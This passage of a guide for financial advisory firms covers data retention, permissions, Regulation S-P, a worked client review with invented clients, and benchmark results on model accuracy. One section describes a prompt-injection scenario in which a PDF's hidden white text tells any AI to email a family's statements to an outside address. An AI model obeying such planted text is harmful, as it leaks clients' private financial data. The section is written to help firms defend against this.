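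In 2025 Anthropic changed the consumer terms that cover individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) so that it could train on chats unless the user turned the setting off. The change also let it keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training, compared with 30 days otherwise. An adviser on a Pro plan can switch training off, but the firm has no central way to make sure that everyone does. This is a problem for firms with an arrangement like 401 Financial's if their advisers put client data into those accounts.

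Cohen wrote that only Enterprise plans normally protect customers from training. That is too narrow, because Anthropic's commercial terms cover Team as well.

| | Individual plans | Team | Enterprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on chats | Allowed unless the user opts out | Off by default | Off by default |
| Retention | Anthropic's consumer terms | Anthropic's commercial terms | The firm can set its own period |
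| Staff accounts | Each person manages their own | Central, with single sign-on | Central, with automatic removal of leavers |
| Permissions by role | No | Yes | Yes, with finer control |
| Audit log | No | No | Yes |

How long conversations are kept matters even when they aren't used for training. If Claude writes a brief from the Lees' tax return, figures from the return are stored in the conversation as well as in Wealth.com. Deleting conversations quickly limits what a thief could find, but a firm must first work out which ones the law requires it to archive.

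Anthropic changed its retention policy in September 2026, when it launched Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so earlier summaries of Claude's retention terms may be out of date. Cohen, citing CNBC, describes the safeguards as a way to give Enterprise customers more control over how Anthropic reviews, stores and manages their data. A promise not to train on conversations doesn't rule out review by employees or automated systems. A firm should ask Anthropic in writing how long it keeps conversations, when its staff may read them, and whether the answers differ between models.

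Enterprise customers can also hold their own encryption keys for stored chats and files. They can keep the model's processing inside the United States for a 10% higher token price.

### Who may use what

Permissions in Claude can narrow what an employee sees, but they shouldn't be the only barrier. A connector normally follows each employee's permissions in Tamarac or Wealthbox, so a firm has to fix those permissions before connecting either system. Many small offices let everyone see every client, and Claude makes that access easier to exploit because an employee can use one question to search records that used to take an afternoon to open.

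Within Claude, the firm can give each role the connectors it requires. An adviser preparing reviews needs the reporting, planning and CRM connectors. A marketing assistant who runs the advertising check needs the skill for it but no client data. The person who manages the settings should preferably not be the heaviest user, who has the most reason to loosen them.

On 5 November Anthropic added several security features to Enterprise, including a security centre, inference hooks, centralised management and additional access controls. Some of these features are still in testing. A hook is a point in a program where a customer can insert its own code, so an inference hook presumably lets a firm inspect a request before the model processes it. A firm could use one to stop any message that contains a Social Security number, but a programmer would have to write and maintain the check.

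The settings also need regular review because Anthropic keeps adding features, some of which are on by default. A new version of projects, in which users give Claude ongoing related work, starts turning on for eligible Team customers on 9 December unless an owner disables it. Claude Meetings, which joins video calls and keeps a transcript, is available by default on Team and off by default on Enterprise. According to Runbear, it does not join calls with outside guests unless an administrator allows it. Clients are outside guests, so allowing this affects their privacy as well as the firm's convenience.

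### Regulation S-P

Regulation S-P is the SEC's privacy rule for broker-dealers, investment companies and SEC-registered advisers. It requires them to tell customers how they share personal information, to keep written policies for protecting it and to dispose of it safely. Most advisers with less than $100 million under management register with a state rather than the SEC, and generally fall under the Federal Trade Commission's similar Safeguards Rule.

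The SEC strengthened Regulation S-P in 2024, giving advisers with at least $1.5 billion in assets under management until 3 December 2025 to comply and smaller ones until 3 June 2026. A firm now needs a written plan for responding to a breach. If someone has gained, or has probably gained, unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, the firm must notify the people affected as soon as practicable and within 30 days of learning of the access. It can skip the notice only if it investigates and finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely.

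The amended rule also covers service providers, meaning companies that receive or process customer information while serving the firm. Anthropic is one once Claude reads a client's account, and so are the companies behind the connectors. The firm must have policies for choosing and monitoring these providers and make sure they report a breach to it within 72 hours. The firm can hire a provider to send the notices to clients, but remains responsible for them.

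Someone has to read Anthropic's contract and find the clause on breach notices. The firm should also list what each connector transmits, rather than assume that they all withhold Social Security numbers. Schwab withholds them, but a tax return in Wealth.com normally contains one.

### When a document misdirects the agent

A language model receives the adviser's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to work on. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in something the model will read, a technique called prompt injection.

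Suppose the Lees forward a PDF from someone who claims to be their new accountant. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to email the family's latest statements to an outside address. The adviser asks Claude to summarise the PDF. Claude will probably ignore the instruction, because Anthropic trains its models to resist such attacks, but no AI company can guarantee that its model always will. If Claude sends the statements, the firm may have to notify the Lees under Regulation S-P.

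The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. An adviser's set-up can easily have all three, because the tool needs client records, incoming email and outgoing email to be useful. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Sending is usually the easiest to restrict, by requiring a person to approve every email and every change to another system. The approver has to read the recipient's address and the attachments each time, and people tend to stop doing this after many harmless requests.

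New features can create new ways for client data to leave the firm. For example, since 24 November Claude has been able to send files to connected apps. This feature is still in testing and is off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner enables it, so a firm with no particular use for it can leave it off. The planned Schwab connector is read-only, so Claude can't use it to transfer a client's money, which would be the worst outcome. A misdirected agent could still draft a convincing transfer request for a human to carry out, so staff should keep confirming such requests by calling the client on a known number.

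### Security outside the firm

A firm that sets up its own side carefully still depends on the security of Anthropic and of every company behind a connector. If criminals stole only customers' contact and account details from one of these companies, the Lees' finances would be safe. But the criminals could send advisers a believable message about their Claude subscription and ask them to log in. Staff should open Claude from a saved address, not from a link in an email.

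An advisory firm may connect half a dozen outside companies to Claude in its first week. Any connections it doesn't use are worth removing, along with their logins.

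## Meeting preparation, portfolio review and follow-up

A client review is a natural first task to try once a firm has connected its systems, because it uses nearly all of them. Reviews also create a lot of work outside the meeting. According to a figure from the adviser researcher Kitces, which Anthropic cited at the launch and Blanco repeats, a typical practice spends only a sixth of its time in client meetings and the rest on preparing, planning and documenting.

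Ruth and Paul Harris and all their figures are invented. Paul is 63, Ruth is 59, and both still work. They have $700,000 in a joint taxable account and $500,000 in Paul's individual retirement account (IRA), both at Schwab. Their investment policy statement sets a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. They will meet their adviser on Tuesday 8 December. The adviser uses Tamarac, MoneyGuidePro, Wealthbox, Wealth.com and Zocks.

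### The brief before the meeting

Claude takes the holdings and returns for the brief from Tamarac, which collects them from Schwab. It gets the retirement projection from MoneyGuidePro, last year's meeting notes from Zocks, and the unfinished tasks from Wealthbox.

Anthropic's earlier *client-review* skill gives a fair idea of the result. Its output includes a one-page summary, a table of returns, a comparison with a benchmark, and the three holdings that helped and hurt most. The agenda takes less than half an hour: two or three minutes for the markets, five for performance, five for the mix of investments, five to ten for changes in the clients' lives, and five for next steps.

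The adviser decides the focus of the meeting. The skill's closing notes recommend leading with what the client cares about, but its agenda opens with the markets. Last year Ruth asked whether she could stop working at 62, so the adviser moves that question to the top of the agenda. The skill also prompts Claude to suggest rebalancing, tax savings, Roth conversions, insurance reviews and changes of beneficiary. The Harrises won't get through all of these in one meeting, so the adviser picks two.

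The wording of a request also affects the response. Anthropic's *Prepare client reviews, build financial plans, and generate investment proposals* gives sample requests for the earlier plugin. One asks for a family's quarterly review. Another asks for a proposal that moves a client from a 60/40 mix into more alternative investments, and Claude will presumably argue for the move. An adviser who hasn't decided whether the move is a good idea should ask that first.

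Some failures in a brief are easy to see. If the link to MoneyGuidePro is down, the projection is missing. If a colleague finished a task but never closed it in Wealthbox, the brief lists it as outstanding and the Harrises will correct the adviser, which is embarrassing but harmless. An old projection is harder to spot. If someone last ran the plan in March and Paul took a pay cut in June, the brief contains a retirement date that no longer holds, and the only sign of this is the date beside the figure.

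### The portfolio review

The usual remedy for drift is rebalancing, which Fidelity's *Tax-smart investing* describes as restoring the original mix.

The Harrises' accounts hold $1.2 million, of which $816,000, or 68%, is in shares. Their target is 60%, or $720,000, so Claude's draft proposes selling $96,000 of shares and buying bonds with the money.

The firm's tolerance determines whether a gap is worth acting on. Anthropic's *Portfolio Rebalance* (2026) flags any allocation more than three to five percentage points from its target, so it would flag the Harrises, who are eight points over. This skill dates from May and may differ from the one in the adviser package.

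The next decision is which account to sell from. Suppose 40% of the value of the shares in the Harrises' joint account is untaxed gain. Selling $96,000 there realises a gain of $38,400, and at a tax rate of 15% they owe $5,760. The same sale inside Paul's IRA triggers no tax now, because the owner of an IRA pays tax when taking money out. The skill includes instructions for Claude to prefer retirement accounts for this reason, and to consider putting new savings into whatever is below target before selling anything.

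"A 40% gain" is easy to misread. If it means that the shares have risen 40% above what the Harrises paid, the gain on a $96,000 sale is only $27,429 and the tax is $4,114. Both readings give plausible figures, but the adviser can find out which is right by asking for the cost basis in dollars.

In its draft, Claude proposes selling $96,000 of shares inside the IRA, which would trigger no immediate tax. The holdings, target and arithmetic are all correct.

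### The missing pension

During the meeting, Ruth mentions a 401(k) workplace pension from a hospital where she used to work. It holds $300,000, all in bonds. Nobody entered it in the firm's systems, so no connector can access it.

| | Schwab accounts only | With Ruth's 401(k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Held in shares | $816,000 | $816,000 |
| Proportion in shares | 68% | 54.4% |
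| Shares needed for 60% | $720,000 | $900,000 |
| Trade | Sell $96,000 | Buy $84,000 |

The couple already have too little in shares. If the adviser had followed the draft and sold shares, the couple would have ended up with 48% in shares, twelve percentage points below their target. If the firm had sold in the joint account, they would also have paid $5,760 in tax.

Missing data can reverse a recommendation even when the arithmetic is correct. A colleague who checks the draft against Tamarac will also get $96,000, because Tamarac is missing the same data. Someone has to check whether the list of accounts is complete, and switching to a better model or adding a calculator won't provide that check unless the instructions call for it.

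A missing account changes the correct trade by its value times the difference between the target percentage in shares and the account's own. For Ruth's 401(k), that is $300,000 times 60%, or $180,000, which changes the trade from selling $96,000 of shares to buying $84,000. If the missing account had instead held $160,000, all in bonds, no trade would have been needed. If Ruth's 401(k) had been 60% in shares, leaving it out would have made no difference.

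Some firms reasonably set a target only for the accounts they manage, since they can't trade in the others, and under such a target selling $96,000 is correct. skills.sh's *portfolio management systems*, a community-written guide for AI agents, recommends that portfolio software show both the managed accounts and the whole household. The Harrises chose 60% as the right level of risk for their retirement, and Ruth's 401(k) will pay for part of it, so the whole-household view makes more sense for them. A policy statement should specify which accounts its target covers, because Claude can't tell from the 60% figure alone.

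### Finding accounts the firm doesn't hold

Advisers call money like Ruth's "held-away" assets. According to the skills.sh guide, firms usually record these assets by typing them in, linking to employers' plans, or using aggregation services such as Plaid and Yodlee, which collect balances from many institutions. The guide also warns about stale data, wrongly categorised holdings and broken connections. A 401(k) record entered three years ago is better than no record, but its value and investment mix may both be wrong.

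*Zocks debuts Claude plugin with seven skills for financial advisors* (Almazora, 2026) describes a skill that scans recent recorded meetings for mentions of held-away money, such as an old 401(k), an inheritance or the proceeds from selling a business. The skill might have found the hospital's plan before the review, but only if Ruth had mentioned it in one of those meetings.

The Zocks skill also ranks the assets and shows where a discussion about consolidating them stalled, so it seems to be built partly to bring in money. A firm that charges 1% would earn $3,000 a year from managing Ruth's 401(k). The adviser needs only a recent statement to get the portfolio review right. Whether Ruth should move the account is a separate question, and the firm has a conflict of interest in answering it.

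A firm can reduce the risk by editing its skill file. The May rebalancing skill includes the 401(k) in its list of account types, but it contains no step for checking whether any accounts are missing. The firm could add an instruction like this one:

> Before proposing a trade, list every account that appears in the financial plan, the CRM or the meeting notes but not in the reporting system. If there are any, give the last known value of each and ask the adviser for a current statement. If there are none, ask the adviser to confirm that with the client.

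The last sentence matters most, because in the Harrises' case Claude would have found nothing to list.

### Making the trade

After seeing Ruth's statement, the adviser decides to buy the $84,000 of shares inside Paul's IRA, which holds $204,000 in bonds. Selling bonds to buy shares there creates no tax bill. Ruth could instead make the switch inside the 401(k), but the adviser would have to rely on her to do it.

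Claude can draft an order but cannot place it. Betterment's *Anthropic's new plugin changes how advisors should think about AI*, written about the earlier plugin, says that a model can write a rebalancing memo but another system has to place the trades. Betterment sells execution systems to advisers, so it has an interest in separating execution from analysis, but the distinction holds here because Schwab has said it is starting with read-only access.

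A person therefore enters the trade in the firm's trading software, where they can mistype it or, having read the old brief, sell instead of buy. A simple check is whether the Harrises have about $900,000 in shares after the trade, allowing for market movement in between.

### A tax question and an estate question

Paul asks about a Roth conversion, which a friend recommended. Money in a traditional IRA like his has usually not been taxed yet, and he'll pay income tax when he withdraws it. The owner of a Roth IRA pays the tax first, and qualifying withdrawals are tax-free. A conversion moves money from the traditional account to a Roth account, and the amount moved counts as income that year.

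According to Cohen, advisers can use Wealth.com's connector to ask Claude how a Roth conversion would affect a client's taxes. The connector also covers charitable gifts through donor-advised funds, which let a client take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, gave Cohen the example of an adviser asking for the main tax and estate points from the last client meeting, with figures. Claude then looks up both the conversation and the documents.

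Suppose the Harrises expect $190,000 of taxable income in 2026 and Paul wants to convert $50,000. For a married couple, the 22% tax band ends at $211,400 this year. The first $21,400 of the conversion would therefore be taxed at 22% ($4,708) and the remaining $28,600 at 24% ($6,864), for a total of $11,572 in federal tax. A useful draft would include the option of converting only $21,400, which keeps the couple in the 22% band, and the 31 December deadline for the conversion to count for 2026.

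Whether Paul should convert depends partly on the Harrises' future tax rate. If it falls to 12% once they stop working, converting $21,400 now means paying $4,708 in tax to avoid a later bill of $2,568. If they expect higher rates later, converting now could make sense. Medicare premiums depend on income from two years earlier, so a large conversion at 63 could raise Paul's premiums at 65. The adviser suggests waiting until Paul retires and his income drops.

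The most likely problem is an outdated income figure. In December 2026, the latest tax return in Wealth.com will normally be the one for 2025, which won't reflect the pay cut Paul took in June. The draft should therefore show the income figure used, so that the Harrises can correct it. A firm should also ask Wealth.com whether its software or Claude does the tax calculation.

Ruth asks what happens to the IRA if Paul dies first. Claude reads Paul's will in Wealth.com, which leaves everything to her, and drafts an answer saying she will inherit the IRA. But an IRA generally passes to whoever is named on the account's beneficiary form, regardless of the will. If Paul filled in the form during his first marriage and never changed it, his former wife may get the money. As with the missing pension, Claude has read the document correctly, but the answer depends on a different one.

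Wealth.com may have a record of the beneficiaries, but the custodian's form takes precedence. Blanco's list of the data Schwab will supply doesn't include these forms, so the adviser should check Paul's on Schwab's website. If it is out of date, Paul has to sign a new one. A lawyer should handle any changes to the will.

### Notes and CRM updates

Zocks records the meeting, with the Harrises' permission, and writes a summary. Firms without a specialist program can use Claude Meetings, which is still in testing. It can also answer questions and build documents during the call, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026). A firm that already uses Zocks or Jump has little reason to keep a second transcript of the same conversation.

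The Zocks connector is read-only, so Claude can take the summary from Zocks but can't correct it there. From the summary, it drafts new entries for Wealthbox. The Harrises' meeting might produce these:

- Ruth has a 401(k) from a former employer, about $300,000, all in bonds.
- Ruth plans to retire at 62.
- Task for Ruth: send the latest 401(k) statement by Friday 11 December.
- Task for the adviser: check the beneficiary form on Paul's IRA.

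The adviser reads each entry before approving it and stops at the second, because Ruth asked whether she could retire at 62 but didn't say that she would. Summarizing a summary tends to lose this distinction, and the mistake is hard to notice later because the entry looks like any other client fact. If the adviser approves it anyway, Claude will read it next year while preparing the brief, and the adviser may congratulate Ruth on a decision she hasn't made. If someone has updated the plan in MoneyGuidePro to match, the projection will also be wrong.

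Errors in the CRM deserve more of the adviser's attention than errors in the brief, because the brief goes out of date after the meeting. It also helps to record where each fact came from. Writing "Ruth asked about retiring at 62, meeting of 8 December" instead of "retirement age: 62" lets a reader trace the fact back to the conversation.

### The follow-up letter

Claude drafts the letter from the meeting notes and the approved tasks:

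> Dear Ruth and Paul,
>
> Thank you for coming in on Tuesday. Counting Ruth's 401(k), you have less in shares than the 60% we agreed on. Once we have seen a recent statement, we plan to move about $84,000 from bonds to shares inside Paul's IRA. This won't create a tax bill. Ruth, please send us the statement by Friday.
>
> We suggest waiting until Paul retires to do a Roth conversion. We are also checking who is named as beneficiary on his IRA and will write to you about it next week.

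If the adviser prepared the whole review in one conversation, that conversation still contains the original proposal to sell $96,000, and Claude could carry it into the letter. The adviser should compare the letter with the meeting notes rather than with the brief. Drafts like this also often include a helpful-sounding date or offer that nobody promised. If the letter says "next week", the adviser has to meet that deadline or delete the phrase. The firm will generally have to keep the letter and the notes as records, which is another reason to make sure both are accurate before sending the letter.

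Jump's skills also cover this stage, but Rogers' report gives little detail on how they work. A firm trying them could test whether they distinguish Paul asking about a Roth conversion from Paul agreeing to one.

### What else the partners' skills do

Almazora's article mentions seven Zocks skills but describes six, or seven if this year's tax savings and longer-term tax strategies count separately. Besides the search for held-away money and the tax skill, there is one that prepares client materials for a household review. Another identifies what motivates a household financially and who makes its decisions. A third picks the most valuable opportunity for a household and shows three runners-up. The last searches all the firm's clients for lapsed relationships and lists people to call, with a reason and an opening line for each.

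These skills depend on years of recorded conversations, so a firm that installed Zocks last month will get much less from them. They also involve more interpretation than a drift calculation. If Claude infers from Paul talking more in meetings that he makes the household's decisions, the adviser may start addressing him instead of Ruth and lose her trust. Showing the runners-up is sensible because the adviser can see what Claude rejected and disagree.

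55ip's tax transition skill is for clients who arrive with a portfolio that doesn't suit them. Suppose a new client owns $400,000 of one company's shares, bought for $150,000. Selling everything at once would realise a $250,000 gain and, at 15%, cost $37,500 in tax. If the client is willing to pay $10,000 in tax this year, the adviser can sell about $107,000 of the shares and leave the rest for later. A 30% fall in the share price would then cost the client $88,000 on the remaining $293,000, more than twice the tax on selling everything at once.

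Software can calculate many such schedules quickly, but the client has to decide how much risk to accept in return for a smaller tax bill. At the October launch, 55ip's Michael Camp said that "all of us are trying to figure out what the impact ...", according to Rogers.

### Accounts from named firms

Several firms welcomed the tool in the launch coverage, but the coverage doesn't describe a named firm taking a client through a review like the Harrises'. Charlie Rocco, chief executive of Moneco Advisors, told Rogers he expected that querying and updating all the firm's systems in ordinary language would be "a game changer". Shirl Penney of Dynasty Financial Partners, a launch partner, told the festival audience that advisers spend more than 80% of their week on office work. Both men spoke on launch day, so these are hopes rather than results.

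The closest evidence comes from Valmark Financial Group, whose chief information officer has described what its advisers spend on Claude. The figures show that people there use Claude, some of them heavily, but not which tasks they use it for or how well it does them.

Anthropic's *Nevis accelerates advisor productivity with Claude* gives more detail, but about a different product. This customer story is about Nevis, a software company that uses Claude to write meeting notes, follow-up tasks and client emails for advisers. It claims that Nevis saves advisers more than five hours a week, "allowing them to potentially double their client capacity". The time saving is believable, but doubled capacity doesn't follow from it, because an adviser who saves five hours of a 40-hour week can serve about 14% more clients at the same pace.

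Advisory firms had also seen Anthropic's earlier finance agents. In May, InvestmentNews' *As Anthropic deepens its push into finance, RIA execs draw lines* (2026) covered the views of Andrew Altfest of Altfest Personal Wealth Management and Brian Green of Merit Financial Advisors. Both considered building pitch decks and screening client files the easy part. Altfest also founded FP Alpha, which sells planning software to advisers, so he is both a competitor and a possible customer of Anthropic.

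A firm that wants better evidence before buying can ask Anthropic or one of the partners to name a similar firm that has used the tool for a full round of reviews. It can also test the tool on ten households whose reviews it has already finished, and count the accounts, tasks and decisions in the old files that Claude's drafts leave out.

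## Checking the accuracy of what Claude produces

Nobody appears to have published an accuracy test of Claude for Financial Advisors. A direct test would run the package's skills on realistic client records for which the testers already knew the correct answers, then count the mistakes in the briefs. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) has the closest published design. It places AI agents in a simulated workplace with financial statements and transaction ledgers, and has them do calculations and prepare documents as a financial assistant would. The paper is nine months older than the adviser package, and the models have changed since. Other tests cover related work, such as company research, tax assignments and portfolio advice for invented clients.

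### The Finance Agent benchmark

The Finance Agent scores that Anthropic quotes for its models come from Vals AI. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, experts at banks and hedge funds helped it decide to test research into public companies' SEC filings, because nearly all financial analysts do this work. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the original 537 questions, on which the best models of the time struggled to pass 50%.

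Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) explains the harder second version, which has 927 questions. In one, the agent must compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's manage their inventory. The agent has two hours and six tools, including a search of SEC filings and a calculator. Each question comes with a list of weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must include. An answer that fails one of these scores zero, but otherwise it can earn partial credit. Three language models mark the answers. Vals AI runs each model being tested three times and averages the results.

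| Date | Claude model | Version of the test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 537 questions | 55.3% |
| Spring 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 537 questions | 64.37% |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Version 2 | 56.31% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Version 2.1 | 69.47% |

The drop in June reflects the harder test. Opus 4.8 scored 53.92% on version 2, ten points below Opus 4.7's score on the old questions. The rise since then probably mostly reflects real improvement, though the test has changed slightly again.

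Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Fable 5.2 first on 19 November and Opus 5.5 third, with a score of 67.85%. Fable costs more per token but used far fewer tokens, so each question cost $4.83 and took three and a half minutes, compared with $8.91 and 33 minutes for Opus.

These scores include partial credit, which makes them look better than an adviser would find them, because a single wrong figure makes a client brief wrong. In June, requiring a perfect answer lowered scores by 11 to 13 points, and the best models answered only about 46% of questions perfectly. The leading models scored above 70% on summarising filings and simple calculations but no higher than 23% on building financial models. The low modelling scores matter less here than they would at a bank, because most of a meeting brief is closer to summarising and MoneyGuidePro, not Claude, runs the retirement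 projection.

The marking is sometimes debatable too. One question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. A model answered that Centene as a whole didn't owe one but had paid rebates in particular states, including $87.5 million in Missouri. Vals AI marked the answer down because it didn't state that the company owed no rebate. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the answers would mislead anyone.

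### Longer jobs and messier records

An adviser's files are less orderly than SEC filings. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each task came with about 19 files, and the work included choosing between conflicting sources. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. Sonwalkar found that the models "often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs" and that they failed to act on important evidence they had found, errors an adviser can't catch by redoing the arithmetic.

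The data company Handshake AI simulated a junior banker's office, with more than 1,300 emails, a calendar and corrections that arrived late in the job. Claude Opus 5 did best but met the standard on only about 11% of the tasks, according to 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. With partial credit, the top three models averaged around 70%. Many mistakes were small, such as using the wrong figure or omitting an attachment.

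Claude Opus 5.5 scored very differently on two tests of tax work. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) covers 18 tax and benefit amounts for each of 100 households, and Opus 5.5 exactly matched the reference answers 93.7% of the time. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), it passed only 9.2% of attempts at 50 tax assignments, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. Surge AI sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that models still need them. But the two results are compatible, because PolicyEngine scores individual amounts, while Surge AI passes an attempt only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria for the whole assignment. Surge AI's agents also have to find the facts themselves, in a median of 30 files.

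One of Surge AI's clients, Anna, asked whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, because she had lived there for two of the previous five years. But she moved out in August 2024, so she would lose the exclusion if she sold after August 2027. OpenAI's Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Opus mentioned it every time. Astra's error wasn't arithmetical, and neither was Opus 5.5's in another assignment, when it told a separating couple that they weren't legally married and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that unverified assumption.

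### Tests of financial advice

Models do better when researchers give them a short client profile and ask for a portfolio. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf, Meiler and colleagues collected recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable. The portfolios' historical returns were on par with those of professionally managed portfolios.

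King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a less favourable comparison with real advisers, in which 190 professionals and nine models advised the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 per £100,000 over 20 years without making the portfolio much less volatile. Advisers' fees offset much of the difference. Excessive caution is more of a risk in proposals for new clients, because for existing ones Claude should take the target from the investment policy statement.

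Companies that sell competing products report much worse results. The financial technology firm Saturn found that AI models answered financial questions wrongly 57% of the time (*AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, Professional Adviser, 2026). DeepVest, which sells an AI platform to advisers, puts the failure rate of general-purpose tools at about 85% of "real investment tasks". *SEC scrutiny pushes advisors to vet AI tools before examiners ask* (Randall, 2026) reports that figure without the number of tasks, the tools tested or the marking method. DeepVest also counts "no usable results" as a failure alongside wrong calculations and made-up data. Combining them makes the figure of little use to a firm, because an invented balance can cost a client money, while an empty result wastes an adviser's time. The 85% might be right for the tasks DeepVest chose, but firms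 can't apply it to Claude with connectors.

*Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026), NextLadder Ventures' announcement of a benchmark made with Vals AI, fits the pattern in Surge AI's examples.

Imperfect answers can still improve decisions on average. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied the trading records of US investors who began using an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. They shifted 7.6 percentage points from individual shares to index funds, and the expected return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points. This is encouraging for people who would otherwise pick their own shares, but an adviser's clients already have diversified portfolios. General advice would therefore help them less, and a wrong figure could do them more harm.

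### Guessing and inconsistency

Language models sometimes guess when they don't know a fact. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how well a model recalls facts from its training and how often it guesses when it can't. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists this test under general abilities, separately from tests of knowledge work.

A model that often guesses on such a test won't necessarily do so in a client brief. The value of the Harrises' joint account was never in Claude's training data, but Claude reads it from Tamarac when the connector is working.

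The tendency to guess matters when a connector is down, a cost basis is blank, or Claude needs a tax threshold that no connected system supplies. A firm can test for it in a few minutes by switching off one connector and requesting a brief, or by asking for the balance of an account that doesn't exist.

Repeating a request can also change the answer. DeepVest found that several tools gave different answers to identical prompts in different sessions, Randall reports.

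Because of this inconsistency, a single successful trial of a skill is weak evidence that it works reliably. A skill that works 90% of the time will probably pass one trial, but it has only a 59% chance of passing five in a row. A firm should run a new skill several times on the same household and compare the drafts.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on a business problem that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get wrong, and only some of them had access to GPT-4. The spreadsheet they were given looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Consultants without AI were correct about 84% of the time, and those with it were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. GPT-4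 is long out of date, and current models might well solve that problem, but people's tendency to over-rely on AI is harder to change.

Better models may make reviewing harder, because an adviser who finds a mistake in one draft out of fifty, rather than one out of three, will probably start to skim. Omissions are also hard to notice in a well-organised brief because the reader focuses on what is on the page.

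The adviser can write down what they expect before opening the draft, such as "slightly too much in shares, no big withdrawals". A draft that proposes selling $96,000 of shares then needs an explanation. A firm can also occasionally put a deliberate error into a test draft and see whether the reviewer finds it, as long as the draft can't reach a client.

### A checking procedure

The order of the checks matters, because there is no point in verifying 40 figures for the wrong set of accounts.

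1. **Completeness of the accounts.** Confirm that the draft is about the right household, then read the list of accounts and ask the client what is missing. Comparing the draft with the firm's own software would not have revealed Ruth's old 401(k).
2. **Figures against their source.** Open Tamarac or MoneyGuidePro and compare the numbers there. Asking Claude whether a figure is right is not a substitute, because it may repeat the same mistake. For anything Claude calculated, redo the sum from the original inputs.
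3. **Date of the data.** Figures in the same sum need the same date. Suppose a client spends $50,000 of cash on a fund on Monday. If the brief combines Friday's holdings with Monday's cash, the total is $50,000 too low, even though each figure matches its source.
4. **Tax assumptions.** Find the income, filing status, tax year and state that the draft relies on, and confirm them with the client. Look up thresholds on the tax authority's website. Check whether the result includes state tax, which can change the answer to a question like Paul's about a Roth conversion.
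5. **Suitability for the client.** Assume that every number is right and ask whether the proposal still makes sense for these people. This is part of the firm's legal duty to review what it sends out, and it depends on things that may not be in any system, such as how Paul reacted the last time markets fell.

If the first or third check fails, correcting the data and producing a new draft is usually safer than fixing the old one by hand, because the error may have spread into the text. The new draft also needs checking.

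An adviser can get help with the second check by giving the draft and the original data to an AI in a new conversation, without the text of the first one. The AI may spot transposed digits or a total that doesn't add up, but it won't find an account that is missing from both the draft and the data.

### Why checking a few figures isn't enough

Suppose a brief contains *n* figures, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong. The chance of at least one error in the brief is

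1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a brief has 40 figures and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 33%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is 4%. A firm that prepares 200 briefs a year would have about 66 with an error at the higher rate and eight at the lower. At either rate, the tool would seem very accurate to someone looking at one figure at a time.

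Spot checks do little about this. The table shows the chance that a 40-figure brief still contains an error after a reviewer has checked some of the figures and corrected any errors in them.

| Figures checked | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 4% |
| 5 | 30% | 3% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| All 40 | 0% | 0% |

Real errors aren't fully independent. If the Tamarac data is a week old, every figure from Tamarac may be wrong at once, and checking any one of them could reveal the problem. Spot checks are therefore good at finding faults that affect a whole source, but they can easily miss a single wrong figure. An adviser who can't check everything should check one figure from each source and every figure that a decision depends on. The Harrises' rebalancing depends on the value of each account, the amount in shares and the target.

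Nobody has published an error rate for these briefs. PolicyEngine's result for Opus 5.5 implies a rate of 6.3% on tax and benefit calculations, but copying a balance is much easier. A firm can estimate its own rate, though this takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, if someone checks *n* figures and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Ten briefs with 40 figures each and no errors would put the rate below 0.75%. At a rate of 0.75%, 26% of briefs would still contain an error. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need to check 3,000 figures, or 75 briefs, and find no errors.

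Briefs that people write also contain errors, and most firms have probably never counted them. Checking ten old briefs in the same way would give the firm a fairer standard than perfection.

### How long checking takes

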